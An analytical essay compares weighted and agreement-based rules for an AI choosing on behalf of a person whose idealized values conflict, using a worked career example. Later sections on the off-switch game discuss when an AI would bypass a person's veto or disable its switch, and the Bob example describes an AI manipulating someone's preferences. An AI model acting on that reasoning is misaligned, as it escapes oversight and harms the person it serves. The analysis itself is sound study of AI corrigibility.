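Both rules rest on judgments that reasonable people could make differently, but the weighted rule needs more of them. Someone has to decide which extrapolations to include, how to divide them up, what weight each one gets and how their units compare. An agreement rule needs only the first of these decisions, plus a baseline if it is the strict rule. The weighted rule could therefore be more arbitrary, even though both rules require a judgment about which extrapolations to include.

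The results with near-copies and units count more heavily against the weighted rule. Describing the family view as three extrapolations, or using different numbers to represent it, changes nothing about Ana. A rule whose answer depends on such choices needs an argument for using one description over the others, and that argument seems hard to find, judging by the proposals for a common scale. Disagreement about whether an extrapolation is admissible is at least about Ana, and people can give reasons on either side.

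Deciding which extrapolations count, however, is a much blunter judgment than deciding how much weight to give each one. Suppose there is a fourth extrapolation, on which Ana would join a silent religious order and every option except doing nothing is a mistake. A designer may think it barely credible. Under the weighted rule, the designer can give it a weight of 0.02, and if its scores are all around -3, the AI still sends Ana abroad. Under the strict rule, the designer must either ignore it or let it block every action.

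The permissive rule doesn't give anyone a veto, but it still leaves Ana's AI to pick one of three options. A designer who objects to p = 0.40 because nothing supports it over 0.45 has as much reason to object to a random pick.

How arbitrary the weights are therefore depends on why the extrapolations disagree. If the AI lacks a fact about Ana, p is uncertain in the same way as a medical prognosis, and the AI can often improve it with evidence. It may need only enough evidence to show that p is below 3/7. If her values are under-defined, more evidence about where she would end up won't help, and nothing about her supports a weight just below a threshold over one just above it. The boundary around which extrapolations count is then also a choice, but it matters only when an extrapolation close to it would change what the AI may do. The designer can defend including each of Ana's three extrapolations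 far more easily than any exact division of influence between them.

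## How much can an AI do if it acts only on agreement?

With three extrapolations, the strict agreement rule leaves Ana's AI two options, A and B. An option has to beat the baseline under every extrapolation in the table, so admitting another extrapolation can remove options but never add any.

The permissive agreement rule forbids fewer options as more extrapolations are added, because it forbids an option only if some alternative beats it under every extrapolation. As the list grows, an AI following this rule tends towards being free to do anything, whereas one following the strict rule tends towards doing nothing.

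### Fifty extrapolations

Suppose an AI has 50 extrapolations of a person's values, and each has a 0.95 probability of endorsing a given act, or ranking it above the baseline. If the 50 verdicts are independent, the probability that all of them endorse the act is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. With ten extrapolations it would be 60%, and with 100 it would be 0.6%. For an even chance that all 50 endorse the act, each would need a probability of about 0.986 of endorsing it.

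But extrapolations of one person are not independent, because they start from the same memories, attachments and fears and differ only in what the person learns or how she reflects. No version of Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, wants the solar system covered in paperclips. Suppose every version of a person endorses nine acts in ten, such as repairing the brakes on her car, and each version has an independent 50% chance of endorsing each of the other acts. Each extrapolation still endorses 95% of acts, but all 50 now agree on 90% of them.

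If each extrapolation endorses 95% of the possible acts, the share they all endorse can't exceed 95%, however correlated they are, and it can be lower than if they were independent. For example, if each of 20 extrapolations rejects a different 5% of the acts, with no overlap, no act has the support of all 20. A designer who builds one extrapolation around each of a person's competing concerns may produce something like this.

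Even if the idealized versions of Ana disagree about only a tenth of acts, that tenth is unlikely to be random. The versions will agree about her brakes and her tax return, and disagree about where she should live and how much of her life her father should take up. An AI that acts only on agreement could do most of her errands while staying out of the decisions that matter most to her.

### One more extrapolation for Ana

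The silent religious order was easy to dismiss as an account of what Ana values. Suppose instead that the AI finds a fourth extrapolation, on which she cares most about running her own life. On this extrapolation, any job the AI gets her without asking is slightly worse than her current one.

| Option | Extrapolation 1 | Extrapolation 2 | Extrapolation 3 | Extrapolation 4 | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
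| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: flexible job near family | 5 | 4 | 6 | -1 | 4.94 |
| B: research post near family | 6 | 5 | 5 | -1 | 5.27 |
| C: research abroad | 10 | 10 | -1 | -1 | 6.26 |

The last column gives extrapolation 4 a weight of 1% and each of the others 33%. Without extrapolation 4, the weighted values were 5, 5.33 and 6.33, so adding it barely changes them and the AI still sends Ana abroad. Extrapolation 4 gives A, B and C the same score, so no weight on it could change their order. It could only change the AI's choice by making doing nothing the best option, which would require a weight of more than 86%.

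The AI may now only do nothing under the strict rule, even if acting is just slightly worse than doing nothing on extrapolation 4. The permissive rule now allows every option in the table, including doing nothing, because doing nothing ranks best on extrapolation 4 and so no alternative beats it on every extrapolation.

Under this rule, learning more about a person can make the AI less useful to her. An AI that stopped after three extrapolations would get Ana a better job, but one that studied her more carefully and found the fourth would leave her in her current one. A company that wanted to sell a useful assistant would therefore have a motive to stop the search early. The company could also have the AI drop extrapolation 4 as too implausible, but then the AI would no longer be relying on agreement alone.

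### Inertia and pizza toppings

Yudkowsky worried about this kind of paralysis when he published his proposal in 2004. He wanted the AI's influence to depend on how strongly the extrapolated wishes of all humankind agreed. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

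Two days after finishing the essay, he decided that these rules might create too much inertia. If the AI could replace its programmers' first solution only with wide agreement, it might never make a large improvement. He did not want the initial design to "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules", meaning better rules for making rules. He also saw that a requirement to compromise is hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on removing it. So he made the rules about agreement optional for a later design.

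Ana's case has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose her AI could switch from the strict rule to the weighted rule only if every extrapolation favoured the switch. After the switch it would send her abroad, which is worse than doing nothing on extrapolations 3 and 4, so the strict rule prevents the AI from ever switching, just as it prevents the AI from sending her abroad.

A later page on the wiki Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a more relaxed answer to what happens if people's extrapolated wishes fail to agree. The AI acts where they agree and leaves the matter alone where they don't. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop a machine that turns people into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If the wishes seem to agree on nothing, the designers have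 probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating them.

Leaving toppings alone works because people can choose their own. Leaving Ana's career alone is also fine if she is about to choose for herself, but she loses a great deal if the vacancies close while she is too busy with her father to apply. Agreement is also a useful test of the extrapolation method. If an AI's extrapolations of Ana don't even agree that she would rather not be poisoned, the designer should suspect the method. But a designer who keeps replacing the method until the results agree may only be hiding the disagreement. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

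According to the page, it is also possible to help someone whose wishes are incoherent. She might prefer onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could let her choose from all three at once, give her the one she would enjoy most, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Any of these would help her more than refusing to deal with her because no utility function fits her preferences.

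### Which baseline?

The strict rule treats doing nothing as safe by definition. In the table with four extrapolations, doing nothing is worse than A and B on extrapolations 1, 2 and 3, and all three jobs are worse than doing nothing on extrapolation 4, so there is an objection to every option. The objections to doing nothing are much larger than the single objection to A. The strict AI still does nothing, because the rule never tests doing nothing against the jobs.

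A designer could defend this by arguing that it is worse for an AI to harm Ana than to let a harm happen. Many people accept some version of this moral view, but Ana may not hold it on every extrapolation. On extrapolation 3, leaving her father with too little help could be as bad as anything the AI might do to her. A designer who favours inaction has therefore sided with extrapolation 4 on the question where extrapolations 3 and 4 disagree.

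The baseline can also change without the AI doing anything. Suppose Ana's present laboratory is about to close, so she will be unemployed if the AI does nothing. Measured against her present job, unemployment scores -5, -5, -3 and -2 on the four extrapolations. All three new jobs now beat inaction on every extrapolation, so even C passes the strict test. If the designer had told the AI to use her present job as the baseline, none of them would pass. The AI would then do nothing, and Ana would end up unemployed, which all four extrapolations rank last.

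A third possibility is to use Ana's existing plans as the baseline, which is close to what Bewley means by the status quo. If she has arranged to take the flexible job (A) herself, then A is the baseline for the first three extrapolations. On extrapolation 3, B is one unit worse than A and C is seven units worse, so the strict rule forbids the AI to replace A with either. The rule would also make the AI leave her plans alone if she had arranged to take B or go abroad.

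We could try to avoid favouring any one option by using a lottery as the baseline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a model of negotiation between rival moral views in which each view has some chance of deciding the outcome alone if there is no agreement. If Ana's first three extrapolations have equal chances, the baseline is a 2/3 chance of C and a 1/3 chance of A. This lottery scores 8.33, 8 and 1.33 on the three extrapolations, and no single job beats it on all of them. B, the compromise, falls well short on extrapolations 1 and 2.

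A note added to the Arbital page in 2023, which credits Thomas Cederborg, describes a worse problem with this baseline. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would concede almost anything to remove the small chance that one of that 1% becomes dictator. One person's extrapolations could pose a similar threat. Suppose guilt produces a self-punishing version of Ana, with a 1% chance of being dictator, who would choose a life that the first three extrapolations score at -1,000. That chance lowers the baseline by 10 units on each of them, to about -1.8, -2.1 and -8.7. A job that is one unit worse than her present one on all three would then count as an improvement, so agreement means little when the alternative is bad enough.

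When wishes are too divided to extrapolate, Yudkowsky would have a young AI leave the problem pending rather than guess. It would then call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. This is sensible while somebody is supervising the AI and the problem can wait. But if Ana's laboratory closes in the meantime, suspending the AI has the same effect on her as choosing unemployment.

### When the AI can change what a person wants

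Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied a form of agreement between the different people that someone might become. In their model, a person can be in several mental states, and in each state she has a reward function, which scores what the AI does. The AI's actions can move her from one state to another. A policy, meaning a rule for what the AI does in each situation, is "unambiguously desirable" if

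EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(π₀, θ) for every mental state θ she could reach,

where EU(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π, as scored in state θ, and π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. This is the strict agreement rule for policies, except that it allows ties. The AI then picks a desirable policy that no other desirable policy improves on for one state without doing worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues worked out what an AI would do under this objective and seven others in four small invented examples. In one of them, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to show him any, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to show them. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the first step lowers the total by 100 units and each later step raises it by 100. An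 AI that requires agreement will not show him the theories.

It also does nothing for Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and it does not nudge a tired person to become more energetic. It acts only in the fourth example, where it recommends ordinary news instead of clickbait. An objective that forbids the AI from altering how the person's wishes would have developed without it gives the same four results. The other objectives lead to less inaction, but each can produce policies that leave the person worse off than if the AI had never existed, according to at least one of her reward functions.

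The four examples are meant to show how objectives can fail, so inaction in three of them doesn't tell us how often requiring agreement would keep a real assistant from acting. They do show why the failure is hard to fix. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can change the story behind an example so that the influence seems welcome, without changing its mathematical structure. A rule that depends only on the scores can't allow a kindly nudge and forbid the conversion of Bob if the two have the same scores. To treat them differently, a designer has to give the judgment of a tired person less weight than that of someone who has not yet heard the conspiracy theories.

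An AI that uses only admissible extrapolations has already made some decisions of this kind. The reachable states include every self the AI could produce by manipulation, and a designer could leave out most of those. But leaving out Derek the disappointed poet would be hard to justify, because he knows more about a poet's life than Derek the dreamer does.

Agreement does permit action in another example, which is close to Ana's case. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can encourage either choice. The Taylor who becomes a cook would prefer to have chosen cooking, and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would prefer to have chosen teaching, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, though agreement doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the AI might choose by using a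 voting rule or some other method of sharing the gains fairly.

They also concede that doing nothing is hard to define in practice. If an AI has paid Ana's rent for years, doing nothing could mean that she never had the AI, that it stops paying today, or that it keeps paying as usual. They advise more care about influence where the definition is unclear. That is reasonable before an AI is deployed, but once Ana depends on it, it isn't obvious which of the three is the careful choice.

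### Permission without guidance

The permissive rule leads to a different kind of paralysis, in which the AI may act but has no reason to do one thing over another. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) describes this paralysis in someone who wants only to do the most good and is choosing between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation buys and distributes a bed net for about $4.50. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation achieves something as good as saving a young child's life for $757 to $3,197.

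Indirect effects make the choice harder than it looks. Saving children may make the population larger or smaller, since parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up invention. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and so much depends on that risk that a tiny change could outweigh all the direct benefits. Mogensen thinks our evidence about such effects justifies only a wide set of probability functions, and that on at least one of them the wishes do more expected good than the nets.

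He combines this with Walley's rule, also called the maximality rule, which works like the permissive agreement rule. The donor therefore doesn't have to prefer either the nets or the wishes, and may give to whichever she likes. Under the strict rule, with keeping her money as the baseline, she could give to neither if each donation did expected harm on some function in her set.

Mogensen relies on intuition, rather than proof, for the claim that the set must be so wide. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations about charity are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty. Ana's AI has less to be uncertain about, since it is comparing a few jobs for one person. But once it has found extrapolation 4, the permissive rule helps it no more than it helps the donor.

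He also notes that a new alternative can rule out one of two permissible options and leave the other. So an AI that can't choose between the options it has may still make progress by looking for more. Suppose it finds a research post near Ana's family with flexible hours, which scores 7, 6 and 7 on the first three extrapolations. The new post beats A and B on all three, so the permissive rule now forbids them, and the AI only has to choose between the new post and going abroad. Adding extrapolation 4 would undo this if all the jobs scored -1 on it, because the new post would no longer be better than A and B on every extrapolation.

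### Good enough for every extrapolation

An AI can act more often if each extrapolation only has to find an option acceptable, instead of preferring it to the baseline. Let tᵢ be the lowest score that counts as acceptable on extrapolation i. The AI may choose option x if

vᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every admissible extrapolation i.

If we set every threshold at -1, all of Ana's options pass on all four extrapolations. The objection from extrapolation 4 no longer blocks anything, but neither does the objection from extrapolation 3 to the laboratory abroad. Any common threshold that lets the AI act despite one objection also lets it act despite the other, because both are one unit below the baseline.

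The designer can separate them by setting the threshold at -1 for extrapolation 4 and 0 for the others, which allows doing nothing, A and B. She then needs a reason to think one reading of Ana would tolerate more than another. The reason could come from within each extrapolation. A woman who values her independence might find a job that someone else arranged a little irritating but bearable, while a devoted daughter might never forgive herself for leaving. If the designer bases the thresholds on judgments of this kind, she doesn't have to compare units across columns. But if she sets them to get the result she wants, she is weighting the extrapolations by plausibility without saying so.

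Thresholds can also be higher than the baseline, so that doing nothing has to pass the same test as every other option. Suppose an option must score at least 2 on extrapolation 3 to be acceptable, because Ana's father needs more help than he gets now. Doing nothing and going abroad then both fail. If the threshold for extrapolation 4 is -1, the AI has to choose A or B. If that threshold is 0, no option is acceptable on every extrapolation, and the AI can report this instead of treating inaction as the answer.

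Small losses can add up. If the AI makes 40 decisions and each leaves Ana half a unit worse off on extrapolation 4, every decision is acceptable on its own, but together they leave her 20 units worse off on that extrapolation. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to the total effect of the AI's decisions.

### Lotteries that everyone accepts

In Arbital's example, a helper can bring only one kind of juice for two people, so it should bring one they both like. If there is no such juice, it should look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a lottery that a whole group will accept. Its motivating case is deciding how to deploy AI systems when a safety team, a compliance team and the affected public may each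 have a minimum standard, often set by comparison with the system already in use.

In one example, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders, but a lottery over the options does. It gives option 1 a probability of 0.25, option 2 a probability of 0.60 and option 3 a probability of 0.15.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
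| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

A lottery can't satisfy every group. If two people each insist on at least a 60% chance of a different option, the chances would have to add up to at least 120%.

We can apply the method to Ana by replacing the stakeholders with her extrapolations. Suppose the AI's only options besides doing nothing are to send her abroad, which scores 10, 10 and -1 on the first three extrapolations, and to have her give up work to nurse her father, which scores -10, -10 and 5. The strict rule forbids both. But a lottery with a 70% chance of going abroad and a 30% chance of nursing has expected scores of 4, 4 and 0.8, so it beats doing nothing on all three.

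By a standard theorem closely related to von Neumann's work on games, some lottery beats the baseline on every extrapolation unless some set of weights gives no option a positive weighted value. Going abroad has a weighted value of 0 or less only if p, the weight on extrapolation 3, is at least 10/11, and full-time nursing does only if p is at most 2/3. No value of p meets both conditions, so a suitable lottery exists. If we add extrapolation 4, on which each of these options scores -1 too, we can put all the weight on it, and then no option has a positive weighted value. So no lottery can beat the baseline on every extrapolation if every act is a mistake on one of them.

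Ana might also object to the lottery. It is acceptable under every extrapolation beforehand, but the draw always produces a life that is worse than doing nothing according to at least one of them. Choo and colleagues give the example of sending 90% of a service's traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. Over thousands of requests, the stakeholders get roughly the mixture they accepted, but Ana gets only one draw for a whole decade. For choices that come up every week, such as whether to spend Saturday in the laboratory or with her father, the AI could get the same mixture without a lottery by dividing her time.

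The method requires little information about each extrapolation. The algorithm proposes a lottery, gets only a yes or no from each stakeholder, and works out a stakeholder's exact standard only after a refusal. It always finds an acceptable lottery or proves that none exists. When there are many stakeholders, the number of questions has to grow at least in proportion to their number, so an AI with thousands of extrapolations would have to run many simulations. Giving up unanimity and looking for the lottery that the most stakeholders accept doesn't make the task easier. Choo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard even with complete information about every stakeholder, so no known method stays fast as the numbers grow.

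A proof that no lottery is acceptable is useful too, because it shows that the AI should look for new options instead of searching further among the old ones. In the case with all four extrapolations, one new option is for Ana's AI to hire a part-time carer for her father without changing her job or home. This might score 1, 1, 2 and 1 on the four extrapolations, with the last score reflecting the extra time she would have to run her own life. It would then pass the strict test, and the permissive rule would forbid doing nothing. On extrapolations 1 and 2, though, it would be worth only a tenth as much as the laboratory abroad.

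## How do the rules differ on gambles, irreversible acts and asking the person?

So far, Ana's AI has usually known what each option would lead to, and it has had to choose at once without asking her anything. A real assistant would act on uncertain forecasts, could often wait, and could talk to the person it serves. Each of these differences changes what the rules require.

### A small weight on a huge loss

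Suppose the AI finds a fourth extrapolation of Ana's values, on which living far from her father would be a catastrophe for her. Going abroad (C) scores -1,000 on it, and the two jobs near home score 0. The AI thinks this extrapolation is very unlikely and gives it a weight of 1%, with 33% for each of the other three.

The original three extrapolations contribute 0.33 × 19 = 6.27 to C's weighted value, and the new one subtracts 10, leaving -3.73. B is worth 5.28 and A 4.95, so the AI chooses B and gets Ana the research post near home. Any loss above 99 on the new extrapolation would move the AI from C to B, and any loss above 627 would make C worse than doing nothing.

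A huge gain can be worse, because it can make the AI do something that is a mistake on almost every extrapolation of Ana's values. Suppose instead that giving away everything she owns scores 1,200 on the 1% extrapolation, where the jobs score 0, and -5 on the other three. Its weighted value is 12 - 4.95 = 7.05, which beats C's 6.27, so the AI gives everything away. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

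The strict agreement rule forbids the gift because three extrapolations rank it below the baseline. Under this rule, an unlikely extrapolation can only block acts. The permissive rule offers less protection here because it allows the gift, which scores higher than any other option on the 1% extrapolation.

The figure of -1,000 depends entirely on the common scale. If the designer has overstated the units of that column by a factor of 20, the loss is 50, C is worth 5.77, and Ana goes abroad after all. An error of this size would be hard to notice. The designer could cap every score at 20 units either way, so that a 1% extrapolation could change an option's weighted value by at most 0.2. But the cap would also understate the loss if this extrapolation were right and the move would ruin Ana's life.

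### Two boxes and a coin

The agreement rules have their own difficulty with gambles. In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle now called opaque sweetening, which we can adapt to Ana. Two sealed boxes each hold a job contract. One job scores 10 on a research extrapolation and 0 on a family one, and the other scores 0 and 10. A fair coin decided which contract went into which box. Someone then added a bonus to the left box, worth one unit on each extrapolation. The AI must pick a box for Ana without looking inside.

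| Coin | Left box (research, family) | Right box (research, family) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11, 1 | 0, 10 |
| Tails | 1, 11 | 10, 0 |
| Expected score | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

The left box has the higher expected score under both extrapolations. But the AI knows that they will disagree about the boxes once it learns how the coin landed, whatever the result. If it landed heads, the left box is better for research and worse for family, and if it landed tails, the reverse is true.

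"Agreement" in the two rules could mean agreement on expected scores, in which case the AI should take the left box, or agreement on results, in which case neither box beats the other. In "Take the Sugar," Hare concludes that one should take the bonus. The right box is the same gamble without the bonus, and over a thousand such choices, always taking the bonus would almost certainly leave Ana ahead on both extrapolations. But she gets only one box, and the AI already knows that seeing inside it would remove the agreement it is acting on.

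The lottery between going abroad and full-time nursing raised the same question, since it passed the strict test only on expected scores. If the rule required agreement on every possible result instead, the AI could do very little. Even taking the flexible job near home (A) could lead to a fatal crash on the way to work, which every extrapolation ranks below staying put. The strict rule therefore probably has to compare expected scores when outcomes are uncertain.

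A strict AI that compares expected scores can have reason to avoid free information. Suppose Ana already holds the right box, and the AI may swap it for the left one. The strict AI will swap. If it opens the boxes first, it finds that the extrapolations disagree and keeps the right box, so its expected score falls from 6 to 5 on both extrapolations. It should therefore give up as much as one unit to avoid looking, much as maximin can require someone to pay a friend not to speak. An AI following the weighted rule never has this reason to avoid free information. With a weight of 0.3 on the family extrapolation, looking would raise its expected weighted value from 6 to 7.5, because it could pick the research job whichever box that was in.

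### Acts that can't be undone

Going abroad is hard to reverse, because Ana's father may die before she can come home. An AI that weights the extrapolations might still go ahead despite the family extrapolation, depending on what it could learn by waiting.

Suppose the AI will know in a year which of the three original extrapolations is right, and that waiting loses d units under each of them. If it sends Ana abroad now and extrapolation 3 is right, it can bring her back to the flexible job, but she ends up k units below the 6 she would have had. If the move is permanent, she stays at -1, so k is 7. The expected loss from sending her now is pk, where p is the weight on extrapolation 3. As long as C is the best option on present evidence, the AI should send her now if pk is less than d.

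With equal weights and d = 1, a permanent move has an expected loss of 7/3, or about 2.33, so the AI waits. If she could return at a loss of 2 units, the expected loss would be 0.67 and the AI would send her at once. At p = 0.05, it sends her even if the move is permanent, because the expected loss is 0.35. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

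If the AI has only a probability q of learning the answer, delaying a permanent step is worthwhile when 7pq is greater than d. With equal weights and d = 1, q has to be above 3/7. If Ana's values are under-defined, there may be no answer to learn, in which case q is 0. Under the weighted rule, a year of waiting is then pure loss, so the AI takes permanent steps soonest where no fact about Ana supports one reading over another.

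Yudkowsky gives a different reason for his advice to leave options open where there is significant spread. He points out that some possible futures may depend on decisions people have not yet made, and that their extrapolated wishes may change as they make them. The AI would be waiting for people to decide, which could be worthwhile even if no amount of observation would reveal the decision in advance. Ana, for example, may not have decided yet what kind of daughter or scientist to be.

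His other instruction, that a young AI should not guess when wishes are too chaotic, can conflict with keeping options open. Keeping them open often takes work, such as persuading the laboratory to hold its post for a year. If the AI suspends itself, it can't do that work, and the laboratory gives the post to somebody else.

The strict rule does not reliably keep options open either. It lets the AI sign Ana up today for ten years at the research post near home (B), because B beats doing nothing on every extrapolation, even if waiting a month would show that the post abroad was right for her. A designer could prevent this by counting the AI's later help as part of what happens if it does nothing now, which is again a choice of baseline. As stated, the rule would also forbid the AI to have the post abroad held for free, because the rule requires an improvement on every extrapolation and a held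 post is worth nothing to her on extrapolation 3.

### What is Ana's answer worth?

Suppose the AI can ask Ana which extrapolation is right and, for now, that she always answers correctly. If she picks extrapolation 1 or 2, the AI sends her abroad for a score of 10. If she picks extrapolation 3, it gets her the flexible job for a score of 6. With equal weights, the expected score is (10 + 10 + 6)/3 = 8.67. Without asking, the AI would send her abroad for an expected score of 6.33. Asking raises the expected score by 2.33, and this increase is called the value of information.

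At p = 0.05, asking gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8 and not asking gives 9.45, so the answer is worth only 0.35. When p is below 3/7, the answer is worth 7p, because it helps only if extrapolation 3 is right, and it then saves Ana 7 units. Its value peaks at 3 units when p is 3/7, where the AI can't choose between B and C, and falls as p rises further.

An AI following the weighted rule stops asking once the burden of a question outweighs the value of the answer. A question that takes a minute is usually a small burden, but this one might leave Ana feeling guilty for weeks. An AI that handles thousands of decisions will also have to make most of them without asking.

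If Ana sometimes misjudges herself, her answer can be worth nothing. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. At p = 0.05, an answer of "family" would raise p only to 0.32, which is still below 3/7. The AI would send her abroad whatever she said, so it has no reason to ask. She would have to be right more than about 93% of the time for her answer to affect the AI's choice. With equal weights, the same 90% reliable answer is worth 1.73 units.

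The strict rule blocks C until the AI has resolved the disagreement with extrapolation 3, however small that extrapolation's weight. An answer that leaves some doubt may not be enough. If Ana says "research" and her answers are right 90% of the time, p falls from 1/3 to about 0.05, which makes extrapolation 3 unlikely but still admissible. The weighted AI would then book her flight, while the strict AI would have to ask again or find her another option.

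The strict rule allows an AI to ask but doesn't require it to. If asking lowers each score by c units, a plan to ask and then act on a correct answer scores 10 - c, 10 - c and 6 - c on the three extrapolations. This beats doing nothing on all three when c is below 6, but so do the jobs near home, and the AI may pick one of those without asking. The permissive rule doesn't require a question either, because going abroad immediately is better than asking first if extrapolation 1 is right, and taking the flexible job immediately is better if extrapolation 3 is right. It does forbid B, the compromise, if asking lowers scores by less than one unit, because asking is then better than B on every extrapolation. Neither rule requires a question because each extrapolation is scored as if it were known to be right, and asking is useful only when the AI doesn't know which one is. A designer who wants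 an agreement-based AI to consult Ana therefore has to add that instruction.

### The off-switch game

A question is only useful if the AI leaves Ana able to act on her answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an AI has a reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

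- It can act straight away, which is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If the human is rational, she lets the robot act exactly when U is positive. A robot that waits for her decision therefore acts in all the good cases and none of the bad ones, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. This is similar to a theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The result requires the human's choice to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would tell the robot nothing about U, and the robot would have no reason to wait.

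Suppose the AI is considering only whether to send Ana abroad. With equal weights, acting at once is worth 6.33. If the AI waits for her approval, she agrees if either research extrapolation is right and refuses if the family one is, so waiting is worth 20/3, or 6.67. The chance to veto is therefore worth 0.33 units, much less than the 2.33 units her full answer was worth, because a veto leaves her in her old job, while an answer could get her a better one.

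If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, the gain from waiting falls to 0.33 - 7e, so a weighted AI would bypass her veto if she erred more than about one time in 21. At p = 0.05, the threshold is about one time in 190. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of what the human wants has no reason to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car, which should not give a toddler on board an off switch. An AI that has run a thousand simulations of Ana's reflection might come to trust her judgment as little as a toddler's.

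A designer might therefore want to make the AI more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between too much certainty and too little. The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human only from her decision. If it can learn about her in other ways, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. An AI that extrapolates Ana's values has another source of information, because it can always run another simulation.

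### When Ana can't compare the options

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuilt the game with an AI that learns a person's utilities from choices she reports. The AI can then carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to her. If she is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes mistakes, deferring is sometimes the best choice, but only if the AI represents its own uncertainty about her utilities. If deferring carries any penalty, an AI that is certain of her utilities never defers, even when she is rational.

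They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A version that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, whereas the three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Similarly, under the weighted rule, an AI that works out W for each of Ana's options and then discards the weights will choose the same job as one that keeps them, but only the one that keeps them has a basis for consulting her.

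Their next result concerns people who have several conflicting utility functions. Suppose Ana must repeatedly choose between B and C, and she weighs research against family a little differently each time. On Monday her weight on family is 0.40 and she picks C, and on Friday it is 0.46 and she picks B. An AI that assumes she has only one utility function will conclude that she makes mistakes, although she has done nothing irrational. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her.

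In their model, this apparent error grows with the conflict between the utilities, which is the difference between one option's lead over another on the first utility and its lead on the second. C beats B by 4 units on extrapolation 1 and loses to B by 6 on extrapolation 3, a difference of 10. For B against A the difference is only 2, so Ana will look about five times as unreliable when choosing between B and C. If repairing her brakes is worth the same on both extrapolations, the difference is 0 and she will always make the same choice.

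Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people report that they can't compare two options, and to have the AI learn several utilities instead of one. No alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person under all of the utilities, though this doesn't guarantee that deferring is the best choice. The result resembles the permissive rule, under which the AI may defer but doesn't have to. Benavoli and colleagues expect such an AI to defer more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

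They also point out that a person's preferences can be incomplete even if the AI's credences about them are precise. For example, an AI might be exactly 80% confident that Ana has no preference between A and B. So a designer can accept precise credences about her without being committed to averaging her extrapolations.

A weighted AI might still ignore Ana when she tells it to stop, if it expects to gain more by doing so. A designer could add a bonus for obeying, but the bonus has to exceed anything the AI could gain by disobeying, so it must grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would leave the AI unable to compare two options that both obey. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose comparing options on obedience first, and on everything else only if they tie. They think this suits a clear command like "shut down" better than a vague or risky one. If a rule against killing had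 the same priority, it might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

### Does an answer find a value or make one?

All the calculations so far treat Ana's answer as a report of something already true about her. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices are different. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes a hard choice as one where two options are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Two very different careers of roughly the same overall value would be an example. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and pass them to people.

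The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports Chang's view that people respond to hard choices by committing or by drifting. Someone who commits puts her whole self behind some feature of an option and so makes it more valuable. If Ana commits to caring for her father, the flexible job may become the best one for her. If she drifts into the same job because it came up first, it remains on a par with the others. *The Parity Model*, by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's project, funded by a British research grant for AI safety, to turn these ideas into a design for AI systems.

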